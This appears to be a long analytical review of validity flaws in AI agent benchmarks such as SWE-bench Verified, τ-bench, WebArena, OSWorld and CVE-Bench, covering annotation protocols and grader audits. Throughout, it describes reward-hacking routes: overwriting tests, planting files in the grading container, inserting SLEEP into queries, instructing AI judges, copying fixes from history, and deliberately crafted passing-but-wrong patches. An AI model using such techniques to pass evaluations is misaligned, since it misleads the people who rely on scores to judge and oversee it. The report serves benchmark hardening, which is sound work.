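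Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench as overestimating performance by 38%. That figure is correct for the do-nothing agent, whose true score is zero, but it is only an upper limit for other agents. An agent that looks up each ticket and correctly refuses deserves to pass, but the grader cannot distinguish it from one that gave up. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the passes in a total score of 35% were legitimate. The project website recommends measuring an agent's process as well as its outcome. In τ-bench, a reviewer could check the log to see whether the agent looked up the ticket before refusing. Reporting the refusal tasks separately would also help, and would not require changing the grader.

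### Measured effects in the other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues designed experiments to measure how much the flaws changed scores, and estimated that grading errors inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the AI judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. The judge also accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A", and the string matching ignores irrelevant additions to an answer.

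For KernelBench, the researchers took three generated programs for each of the easiest-level tasks and had the model o3-mini look for possible bugs and write a test for each. After people checked the tests, the researchers ran them on all the programs from an earlier system, the AI CUDA Engineer. The measured share of correct programs turned out to be about 31 percentage points too high. One faulty program read uninitialised memory whenever it had more parallel threads than data. KernelBench's own tests missed such bugs because they varied only the values in the data, never the shape or memory layout. The 31-point figure applies only to this system's programs, and another system might make fewer such errors.

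SWE-Lancer has the largest possible error because an agent can overwrite the tests and score 100%. Its developers kept the tests in a password-protected ZIP archive inside the agent's environment, but anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password.

OSWorld's flaw lowers scores. Some of its graders find information on live web pages by the names of elements in the pages' code. After one website removed an element called "search-date", the grader that relied on it marked correct work as wrong. Changes like this had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

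But 13 out of 46 is 28%, so the loss could be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed every broken task. Kang's blog post gives the 28% as an underestimate of agents' performance on OSWorld, without mentioning that it covers only the Chrome tasks. OSWorld has 369 tasks altogether, so 13 of them can change the total score by at most 3.5 points.

### Weights, judgement and agreement

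Equal weighting makes the overall scores hard to use. Each part contributes a third of the total, so one task-validity item is worth 3.3 points and one reporting item 2.6. Preventing the agent from seeing the answers counts the same as stating the Python version. SWE-Lancer ranks just above SWE-bench Verified because its reporting is better, even though an agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer by cheating.

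The weight of an outcome item also depends on how many outcome items apply. WebArena uses four types of grader and has ten applicable items, each worth 3.3 points. MLE-bench has only one, which is met if its metric is hard for an agent to exploit. Zhu and colleagues judged it met because the metric is a position on a competition leaderboard, which they considered hard to exploit. If they had judged it unmet, MLE-bench's overall score would have dropped from 94.1 to 60.8. It makes more sense to read the zeros one by one, and to treat a proven exploit as a reason not to trust the score until someone fixes the exploit.

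Many items also require judgement, and the published assessments are not always consistent:

- WebArena failed T.10 because a do-nothing agent can pass a few of its tasks. τ-bench passed T.10, with the comment that its implementation had no vulnerabilities. Zhu and colleagues recorded the τ-bench flaw under string matching and state matching instead, although their introduction uses it as the example of a task-validity failure.
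- SWE-Lancer lost two points for giving agents access to the tests, under T.5 and T.10. KernelBench lost only one for exposing its answers in memory, because it passed T.10.
- WebArena got the point for evidence of its AI judge's accuracy, since its paper reports such a test. The main text of the checklist paper lists WebArena as violating the same item.
- SWE-bench Verified got the point for verified tests, with the comment that the paper mentions no verification. It then failed R.7 for describing no effort to correct flaws, although OpenAI created this subset by having engineers screen the tasks. The reviewers may have been reading the paper on the original SWE-bench.

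Some of these differences come from the checklist's wording. The item on AI judges requires evidence of accuracy, so one reviewer may give the point for any documented test while another expects a good result. Unlike BetterBench, the checklist has no written rule for each score.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often two reviewers would agree. The closest evidence comes from a different rubric, in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026). Two outside coders scored 11 benchmarks on eight dimensions and agreed on 81 of 88 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. On one dimension it was 0.58, because the coders disagreed about the boundary between score levels. With five more benchmarks included, they agreed on 120 of 128 scores in total.

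Those coders had fixed definitions for the scores and had to quote evidence, so agreement on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist could well be lower. Even at the same rate of agreement, two people reviewing τ-bench would disagree on two or three of its 31 applicable items. A review team should have two people score each item separately, write down the evidence, and publish their disagreements with the final scores.

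### Using the checklist to repair CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve one of their own benchmarks, CVE-Bench, in which an agent attacks web applications with known security flaws. Kang said in a talk that it has 40 vulnerabilities and eight classes of attack. The grader checks whether the agent has carried out one of these attacks, such as logging in as an administrator.

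One type of attack is time-based SQL injection. The attacker cannot see what is in the database, but can send a query that makes it pause if some condition is true. The attacker times the replies to learn the contents one yes-or-no answer at a time. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. But the word could appear in the log even if the pause never happened, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points, which would be 13 of the 40 tasks.

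Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues reported in *CVE-Bench* that the best agent exploited at most 13% of the vulnerabilities. A score of 13% cannot fall by 32.5 points, so that drop must come from a different agent or version of the benchmark. It shows how much the flaw could matter, but subtracting it from the published scores would be a mistake.

The researchers found another flaw by investigating a surprising success. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, a post on Kang's blog, describes a GPT-4o agent that kept passing CVE-2024-32986, a difficult task that requires building a malicious website. This type of attack is meant to trick the web application into contacting a forbidden server, but the grader checked only whether something had contacted the server. The agent was on the same internal network and had contacted it directly.

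The fix made the server accept traffic only from the web application. This affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%. Three tasks are only 7.5% of 40, so the 10% is probably a relative change, was calculated over fewer tasks, or includes random variation between runs.

The checklist alone did not identify either flaw. The paper files the SLEEP problem under O.g.1, which requires the reference to include every successful end state, but the grader's actual fault was accepting unsuccessful ones. It files the server problem under T.9, the item on oracle solvers, although following T.10's advice to inspect surprising results exposed it. Reviewers therefore shouldn't spend long choosing the right item for a flaw. Running a weak agent and reading the logs of its unexpected passes is more likely to reveal new flaws.

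### How developers report their own compliance

Developers can also use the checklist to describe their own benchmarks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for Agent4Sci in *Automating ML for Science*. For each of Agent4Sci's 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks, an agent has 12 hours to improve on the best published model. The paper's appendix covers the checklist's three parts in two paragraphs and gives no scores for individual items.

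On task validity, Zhong and colleagues write that each task runs in a container built from a human-verified reproduction of the published result, and that the agent cannot reach the test data. They also cite a pilot study on unmodified scientific code where agents gamed the evaluation in 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test set. On outcome validity, they describe using a separate agent to calculate the scores and another to audit each run for cheating. On reporting, they list public code and data, variation between runs, and two baselines. They say the main gap is the lack of a human-researcher baseline.

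Much of this is good evidence, because it describes what the developers did and points to the details. The pilot study is what T.10 calls for. The evidence for the auditor is more limited. Auditors from three model families flagged all five known cases of gaming from the pilot, and people agreed with 15 sampled reports on clean runs. But the researchers already knew about those five cases, so the test is weak evidence that an auditor would catch subtler cheating.

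The summary also omits contamination of the models' training data (R.3) and plans to update the tasks (R.4), gaps that a list of item scores would have exposed. It refers to "human-verified reproduction", but elsewhere in the appendix Zhong and colleagues report that six of the 20 reproductions differed from the published result by more than random variation. Some of the differences were large. For GTPBD, a benchmark on satellite images of farmland, the published score was 57.16 and the reproduction reached 69.87, because the available test set lacked images from five countries with the most difficult terrain.

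Agents start from the reproduced score, so the improvements are still measured against a fair baseline, though on an easier test. Zhong and colleagues disclose all of this, but a reader who stopped at the compliance statement would miss it. If they had answered each checklist item with a sentence of evidence, they would have noted the missing images under T.7, the item on verified reference data.

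## Having engineers re-annotate every task: SWE-bench Verified

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues gave SWE-bench Verified full marks for task validity, which includes whether each task is solvable. Seven months later, OpenAI judged that 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks were extremely difficult or impossible to solve. To find such tasks, people have to read them one at a time. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented attempt to do this. OpenAI published the instructions and the annotators' labels, and later rechecked part of the result.

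### What the annotators did

OpenAI had found three problems in the original SWE-bench: tests that reject correct solutions, vague issue texts, and environments that make tests fail whatever the agent does. To address the environment problem, it worked with SWE-bench's developers on new evaluation software that runs each task in its own container. For the other two problems, it recruited 93 software developers with Python experience, who reviewed 1,699 tasks randomly chosen from the benchmark's 2,294.

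OpenAI's engineers first carefully labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to build an entrance test for annotators. Every candidate received detailed feedback and had to pass the test. Annotators didn't need prior expertise in the projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* set out the work on each task:

1. Open the original pull request, which contains the gold patch, and look through the relevant code.
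2. Read the issue text without following links or reading the discussion below it, because an agent sees only the main text. Rate how well specified it is and explain the rating in at least 100 characters.
3. Read the gold patch and the new tests. Rate whether the tests would pass every reasonable solution, and explain again.
4. Estimate how long the fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.
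5. Answer yes or no to whether the task has any other major problem, with an optional note, and give a confidence level from 1 to 5.

Both ratings use a scale from 0 to 3.

| Severity | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution requires | Every possible solution passes |
| 1 | There are gaps, but one sensible reading | Most correct solutions pass; some unusual ones may not |
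| 2 | Vague, so it is unclear what success would look like | Some perfectly reasonable solutions may fail |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad, or aimed at something other than the issue |

The instructions use scikit-learn-14520, the task with the exact deprecation warning, as the example of a score of 2 for issue text and a score of 3 for tests.

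Three annotators labelled each task separately, and OpenAI kept the highest severity given for each question. It removed a task if the severity on either question was 2 or 3, or if any annotator reported another major problem, so one annotator's objection was enough to remove a task.

### What they removed

At least one annotator flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issue text and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other problems. Since the first two figures add up to 99.4% but only 68.3% of the tasks were removed, at least 31% must have been flagged for both flaws.

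About 539 tasks passed the filter. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take over an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. Only 45 of the 500 are longer tasks, compared with about 377 (22.2%) in the full sample. The filter therefore removed nearly 90% of the longer tasks and a little over 60% of the shorter ones.

Large fixes probably fared worse because they introduce more names, messages and behaviours that a test can depend on. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University grouped OpenAI's public labels by how much the annotators agreed. The gold patch averaged 78 lines when all three annotators had objected to the tests, compared with 14 when all three had accepted them.

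This loss narrowed what the benchmark measures. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the result as a set of small, clearly described bug fixes, without the vague requests that working engineers often have to interpret.

### Did GPT-4o improve only because the tasks were easier?

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified using Agentless, an open-source program that guides a model through locating and fixing a bug. Some of this increase could have come from the shift towards shorter tasks, so OpenAI also compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty, averaged over several such programs. Scores within the bands rose, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold most of the tasks. They would have stayed the same if the filter had only changed the mix of easy and hard tasks.

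This is good evidence that the filter removed unfair tasks as well as hard ones, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from removing each kind. One band runs from 15 minutes to an hour, and if the filter also favoured small patches within that band, the remaining tasks would still be somewhat easier. OpenAI also ran each program only once.

The two scores also give a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the removed tasks. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that survived the filter, the surviving 31.7% account for about 10.5 of GPT-4o's original 16 percentage points (0.332 × 0.317). The other 5.5 points must come from the removed 68.3%, so GPT-4o passed about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI discarded. Many of the discarded tasks were therefore solvable. OpenAI accepted this in advance and described its filter as probably overzealous.

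### What the "highest label wins" rule costs

Removing a task after a single objection, as OpenAI did, catches more bad tasks but also discards more good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each annotator wrongly flags 10% of good tasks and misses 40% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. A good task stays only if all three annotators clear it, which happens 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. A bad task stays only if all three miss the flaw, which happens 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time.

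| Remove a task if | Good tasks removed | Bad tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| The only annotator objects | 10% | 40% |
| Any of three annotators objects | 27.1% | 6.4% |
| At least two of three object | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All three object | 0.1% | 78.4% |

Losing 27% of the good tasks to catch nearly all the bad ones is reasonable when a benchmark has more tasks than it needs. The same rule would hurt a benchmark of 50 expensive tasks, where a majority vote or a discussion between annotators might make more sense.

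Most flags came from only one or two of a task's three annotators. According to *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, at least one annotator found the issue text underspecified in about 650 tasks, but all three did in only 61. At least one found the tests unfair in about 1,040 tasks, and all three did in 321.

The labels were far from random, though. If three people had flagged tests at random, at a rate that produced the same 61.1%, they would have agreed on about 33 tasks instead of 321. But this agreement also means the annotators' judgements were not independent. Annotators who tend to notice the same flaws may also tend to miss the same ones, in which case the true share of bad tasks kept is higher than 6.4%.

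### The question OpenAI did not ask

The tests section of the instructions is headed "False Negatives", meaning correct solutions that the tests reject. OpenAI asked annotators to look for tests that rely on details missing from the issue, which it said were usually new functions, variable names or error messages. It gave them no rating scale for tests that accept incorrect solutions. Annotators could report such tests only by answering yes under "other issues" and adding a note.

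This made sense at the time because OpenAI was worried about underestimating what its models could do. It also means that the "Verified" label is little assurance against false passes, which Yu, Cao and colleagues later found in large numbers.

The scale's wording is easy to misread on this point. A 0 means that the tests "perfectly cover all possible solutions", that is, they accept every correct solution. The Zhejiang researchers call this rating "test coverage" and define poor coverage as a test suite that may let incorrect solutions pass, but their opening example is a test that is too strict. The issue in django-15869 asks for a warning that the `length_is` template feature is going away, and the test requires an exact wording that the issue never gives. A high severity in OpenAI's labels therefore indicates a risk that the tests will reject correct solutions.

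### The re-audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the tasks, so it reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

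The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, in the tests, the description or both.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which enforce a particular way of implementing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for pylint-4551 are narrow, because they depend on the unmentioned function name `get_annotation`.

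The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in an algebra library that finds values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue reports that the function omits the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. An agent can fix this without changing the rest of the function. However, the developer's pull request resolved three separate issues, and one of its changes made the function work when p is not prime. The task description comes from only one of these issues, but the tests check all three. OpenAI often saw models make the requested fix and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

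OpenAI reported that narrow and wide tests both reject correct work. Some later papers miscite this audit as evidence that the benchmark's tests accept wrong patches. The term "wide" may add to the confusion because it can suggest a lenient test, while a wide test requires more than the task does.

### How many of the 500 are flawed?

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers judged correctly, this is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. If a tenth of those are also flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark is 23.6%.

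The 59.4% is much higher than either figure because OpenAI drew its sample from tasks that o3 failed. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are far more common among failed tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. Sampling failures was an efficient way to find flaws, but the result is weak evidence about the tasks that o3 solved. Some of those may also be flawed, since a model that memorized a fix in training can pass an unfair test. The sample would also miss most tests that accept wrong work, because those tests help models pass.

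An earlier outside check had produced a lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Brand and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in June 2025, based it on 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They meant to be strict, so that the estimate would be an upper bound. For example, they counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes.

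OpenAI's minimum is well above that upper bound, partly because OpenAI audited more tasks, including those that o3 solved only some of the time. OpenAI also found flaws in a much larger share of the tasks it audited. Six engineers reviewed each task and a team confirmed their findings, which gave them more chances to notice a problem. The two audits may also have applied different standards. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still repeats the estimate of 5% to 10%.

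That page also reports that Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers, a problem no annotator could have found by reading the tasks. Some of the tests for those 16 need network access, for instance, and some need versions of other software that conflict with the project's code.

### Why three careful annotators missed these flaws

The annotation instructions describe the flaw in pylint-4551, tests that rely on a function name introduced in the gold patch, but all three annotators still rated the task's tests 0 or 1. One likely reason is the order of the steps. Annotators opened the gold patch before they judged whether the issue was clear, and saw it again just before they judged the tests. A test that imports `get_annotation` looks natural to someone who has already read the patch that creates it, and it takes deliberate effort to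 imagine never having seen that name.

The time estimates support the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had engineers fix four SWE-bench Verified issues that annotators had rated at under 15 minutes. Brand and Denain report that the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks is a very small sample, and the engineers may have known the code less well than the estimates assumed. But annotators who had just read the answer could easily have underestimated how long it would take to find.

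The Zhejiang researchers cleaned OpenAI's labels before using them to test an AI annotator. Two of them reread the tasks on which all three annotators had agreed and dropped 148, mainly because a test required an exact error message that the description never gave. Nearly all of the 148 came from the roughly 660 tasks whose tests every annotator had accepted, or about 22% of that group. The two researchers also dropped 34 tasks, mainly because the annotators had rated the issue text clear although key details were available only through external links. The instructions had told annotators not to open those links, but the pull request would often have revealed the same details.

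Some of the 148 tests may be fair, since an agent can sometimes guess a message from similar ones nearby in the code. Even so, independent mistakes are unlikely to explain the number. Under the invented rates above, and with half of all tasks flawed to begin with, about 8% of the surviving tasks would be bad, but OpenAI found at least 16.4%. Independent annotators would each have to miss more than half of the flaws to produce that result. More likely, all three tended to miss the same flaws because they had the same instructions and had read the same solution. If so, a fourth or fifth annotator working the same way would help less than the formula implies.

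OpenAI deliberately kept tasks whose tests were rated 1 on the severity scale, meaning that the tests may fail some unusual but correct solutions. A solution that looked unusual to an annotator in 2024 may have been one that models often wrote in 2026.

Finally, the instructions did not ask anyone to attempt a task or run a test. The clearest sign of an unfair test is a correct solution that fails it, and in 2024 there were few such solutions to examine. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of even the cleaned tasks, mostly for reasons other than flaws in the tasks, so its failures were a poor guide to those flaws. By 2026 models failed so few tasks that it was worth reading each failure.

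A team that reuses OpenAI's protocol can fix much of this with little extra work. Annotators should rate the issue text before they see the solution, and someone should attempt at least a sample of the tasks with only the information an agent gets. The tests need two ratings, one for rejecting correct work and one for accepting incorrect work. A single objection should lead to a second review, as it did in the 2026 audit, instead of automatic removal. If six reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of good tasks independently, automatic removal would discard about 47% of the good tasks.

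The main obstacle to having engineers re-annotate every task is cost. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* repeats an earlier estimate of about $100 and just over one person-hour per task, which would come to roughly $170,000 for 1,699 tasks. For its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had software and AI agents screen the tasks before engineers saw them.

### The same rubric in seven other languages

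For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), ByteDance's Seed team applied OpenAI's guidelines to issues in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. It hired 68 annotators through outsourcing, each with a relevant degree and at least two years' experience in the language, and trained them for an hour. Two annotators labelled each task and then reviewed each other's work.

They kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks, removing 34%, about half of OpenAI's rate. The projects were different and the tasks may have been better, but the protocol alone would lower the removal rate. Two annotators raise fewer objections than three, and when they discuss a task, one can persuade the other to drop an objection, even a correct one.

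The Zhejiang researchers cleaned these labels in the same way and dropped 384 tasks from the test ratings. If nearly all of them were tasks whose tests both annotators had accepted, as in the Python data, about 23% of the accepted tasks were dropped. These annotators followed the same guidelines as OpenAI's but worked in different languages, and they apparently overlooked the unstated error messages about as often.

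### Correcting the answers in τ-bench

τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, has no unit tests to rate, so a reviewer has to work out from the company's policy what the agent should have done and compare that with the reference answer. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *SABER* for all 50 airline tasks and all 115 retail tasks. They describe no severity scale or vote, but for the airline tasks they corrected, they list the policy rule, the old and new answers, and the reason for the change, so a reader can dispute each correction.

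In one airline task, an agent that followed the policy failed because the reference answer was wrong. The policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking. This customer wanted to do neither, but the reference answer included a $150 certificate.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the airline instructions and 53 of the retail instructions given to the simulated customer lacked necessary details. In one case, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. The agent's result then depends partly on which card the simulated customer names.

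On the airline tasks, the corrections moved GPT-5 from last to first among the three models tested. Its score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 51.3% to 72.1% and Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. The scores are averages of three runs, so some of the change is noise, but GPT-5's gain of 34 percentage points is far more than noise could plausibly explain.

Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, adopted many of the Amazon team's fixes in its own update, as it acknowledges in its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for agents instead leaves out the faulty tasks and keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, according to its *Benchmark* page for τ-bench. This avoids arguments about how to correct the tasks, but it makes each remaining task worth nearly four percentage points.

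### Waiting for users to complain

OSWorld's developers relied on users to report problems with the benchmark, which consists of desktop computer tasks. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that about ten people spent roughly two months working on some 300 problems raised by outside organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. The developers had spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release.

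Many of the reports concern solutions nobody had anticipated. One task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them can be double-spaced or left alone, depending on how the agent selects the text, and the grader should accept both. Another task asks the agent to join two data files but doesn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. A reviewer who already has one good answer in mind can easily overlook the others, but a few hundred runs by different agents will reveal many of them.

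User reports are an easy way to find flaws, but they are probably biased, because a company has much more reason to complain about a bad grader when its agent loses points than when it gains them. XLANG Lab found that most users had little motivation to report anything, and that some instead changed the tasks in their own copies, so their scores couldn't be compared with anyone else's.

### Reviewing runs instead of tasks

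WebArena is another case in which a careful first annotation missed many errors. In *WebArena* (2023), two people annotated the answer to each information-seeking question, and a third settled disagreements. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that the developers of a web agent later reviewed the benchmark and corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels. For *WebArena Verified*, another team audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced text matching with stricter comparisons of values. False failures fell by about 11% for the one agent the team evaluated.

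Reviewers can also start from what agents did. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviewed every run that the automatic grader had marked as a fail on a smaller version of WebArena. Reviewers changed a fail to a pass only if the agent had demonstrably met the requirements and the grader was at fault, for instance because it accepted only one answer format. They treated the state of the website as the strongest evidence, followed by screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. The agent's own notes could support a correction but never override the state of the website.

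This method avoids the hindsight problem, because the reviewer judges a real attempt instead of imagining one. But the reviewers did not recheck the runs that the grader had passed, so an agent's corrected score could rise but not fall.

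## Testing whether a grader accepts wrong work

The re-annotation projects looked mainly for false fails. A reviewer can look for false passes by submitting wrong work and checking whether the grader accepts it.

A grader may accept wrong work because the agent can interfere with the grading, or because the tests check too little. The Agent-Eval Checklist, presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), deals mostly with interference. It has 30 yes-or-no questions for developers to answer before release.

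### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues collected reported cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes of flaw:

- poor isolation between agent and grader
- answers within the agent's reach
- graders that run the agent's output as code
- AI judges that the agent's text can instruct
- weak string matching
- gaps in the grading logic
- trust in results that the agent can alter
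- excessive permissions

Six of the checklist's seven categories cover these classes, and the seventh asks for trial attacks.

| Category | Questions | What the reviewer checks | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Grading happens outside the agent's container; the agent cannot read the answers or change the tests | The tests, the answers and the recorded result |
| Input handling | 4 | The grader never runs the agent's text as code and accepts only a fixed format | The grading program |
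| AI judge | 5 | Markers separate the agent's text from the judge's instructions; fixed rules double-check the verdict | The judge's independence |
| Scoring | 5 | Short answers need a near-exact match; crashed tasks stay in the total | The link between a correct answer and a point |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Every type of task gets a real check; an agent that does nothing scores zero | Against points for no work |
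| Permissions | 5 | The agent has only the access its task needs | The machine running the benchmark |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Someone has reviewed the scoring code as an attacker would, and attacked the whole pipeline | Against flaws the other questions miss |

SWE-bench Verified shows why so many checklist questions are about isolation. Its tests run in the same container as the agent's patch, and the grader restores the original test files but leaves any other files the agent added in place. One such file can change the reported result of nearly every task. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also covers whether agents can reach the answers, but has less guidance on where the grader should run.

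If an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, excluding the crashed tasks raises its score from 40% to 50%.

The evaluation-logic questions would have caught a flaw in the code around MLE-bench's metric, which Zhu and colleagues had judged hard to exploit. If the scoring code hits an error, MLE-bench records no score, and later steps do not treat the missing score as a failure. The same category also counts a task as flawed if an agent that does nothing earns a point on it. All of τ-bench's refusal tasks break this rule. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is less strict and only calls for developers to report the do-nothing agent's score.

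Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make other flaws worse. AgentBench's database tasks can run part of an agent's answer as code, and the program that runs it can also control the host machine, although the tasks never need that control.

The checklist barely addresses whether the tests cover the task. A coding benchmark could satisfy the first 28 questions and still include a test as incomplete as the one for seaborn-3010. Only the two questions on adversarial testing might lead a reviewer to find that flaw.

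### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, an AI system that audits benchmarks automatically. It maps how a benchmark grades work, searches the code for the eight classes of flaw, and builds an attack that tries to get the highest score without solving any tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model during a real run.

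BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and scored above 90% on nine of them. The exception was AgentBench, which has many different kinds of task. The attack passed every database task in AgentBench.

Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so one weakness in shared code could do more damage than dozens of task-specific bugs. A reviewer with little time should start with the code that grades every task.

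The scores also depend on how good the attack is. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that the team's attack scored 73% on OSWorld in an earlier round in April. In the May paper, the attack scored above 90%, probably because the team had improved it.

A successful attack shows that a high score could come from cheating, but it doesn't show that any published score did. Wang and colleagues cite one real case, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1. It had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but about a quarter of its correct answers came from copying the fixes from the projects' version history.

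### Measuring how many tasks accept a wrong patch

An attack on shared code can pass every task, so its score reveals nothing about the quality of each task's tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured that separately for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks:

1. An attacking model reads the issue, the tests that the fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It proposes up to three patches that should pass without solving the issue, and must not submit the gold fix.
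2. SWE-bench's own grader runs the patches that the attacker rates as likely to pass.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the gold patch, ignoring spacing and comments, and discards copies.
4. For the remaining patches, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script runs on the gold patch twice, to exclude inputs whose results vary by themselves, and then on the attacker's patch.

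Rajan counts a patch as an exploit, and its task as hackable, if any result differs from the gold patch's. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the tests, and 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. One patch changed the program's behaviour only while two particular tests were running. Another applied the required security options only to the file names that appear in the test.

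Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, running it three times with the gold excerpt and three times without.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31–33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, gold patch hidden | 22–28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in all three rows, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. A published rate should be accompanied by the name of the attacking model, what it could see and how many attempts it had. The number of attempts matters because each run with the gold excerpt found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but the three runs together found 35.

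The most useful rate depends on the purpose. A reviewer looking for weak tests should show the attacker as much as possible. The 32.0% rate is closer to what an agent might achieve during an evaluation, but it is probably still too high because the attacker saw the tests and an agent normally does not.

The hack rate also depends on the attacker in terminal tasks, where an agent works through a command line. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked 102 of these tasks. Before any repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked 37% and Claude Opus 5 hacked 87%. When the attackers could read the grader's code, both hacked at least 95%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns that a weakness with no practical effect at release may become exploitable as agents improve, which is a reason to repeat the attack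 with each new generation of models.

Rajan's SWE-bench sample is also small and not random. It consists of the first 50 tasks in the dataset, minus one whose gold patch failed in Rajan's setup, and covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Even if the sample were random, a result of 11 out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 36%.

On newer benchmarks, Rajan gave Sonnet 5.5 one attempt per task without the tests and one with them. A passing attack counted only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed. The attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, 9 of 112 in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1. Another 35 SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks accepted a patch that the checks could not classify, so the true rate for that attacker could be well above 23%.

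### Why an "exploit" may be the correct fix

The first version of Rajan's paper reported a rate of 28.6%, or 14 of the 49 tasks. It counted every patch that the attacker offered as an exploit and that passed the tests. In three of the 14 tasks, the only passing patches were the gold fix itself, and removing those patches lowered the rate to 22.4%.

This happens because many fixes are only a few lines long, so fixing the bug is the easiest way to pass the tests. The attacker named one of its patches a "minimal true fix". When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches (31%) matched it. When it could see the gold patch and knew to avoid it, only 6 of 141 (4%) matched. Hiding the gold patch makes the attack more realistic, but comparing passing patches with it afterwards becomes more important. Some matches may come from memory, since the attacker could have seen these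 fixes in training.

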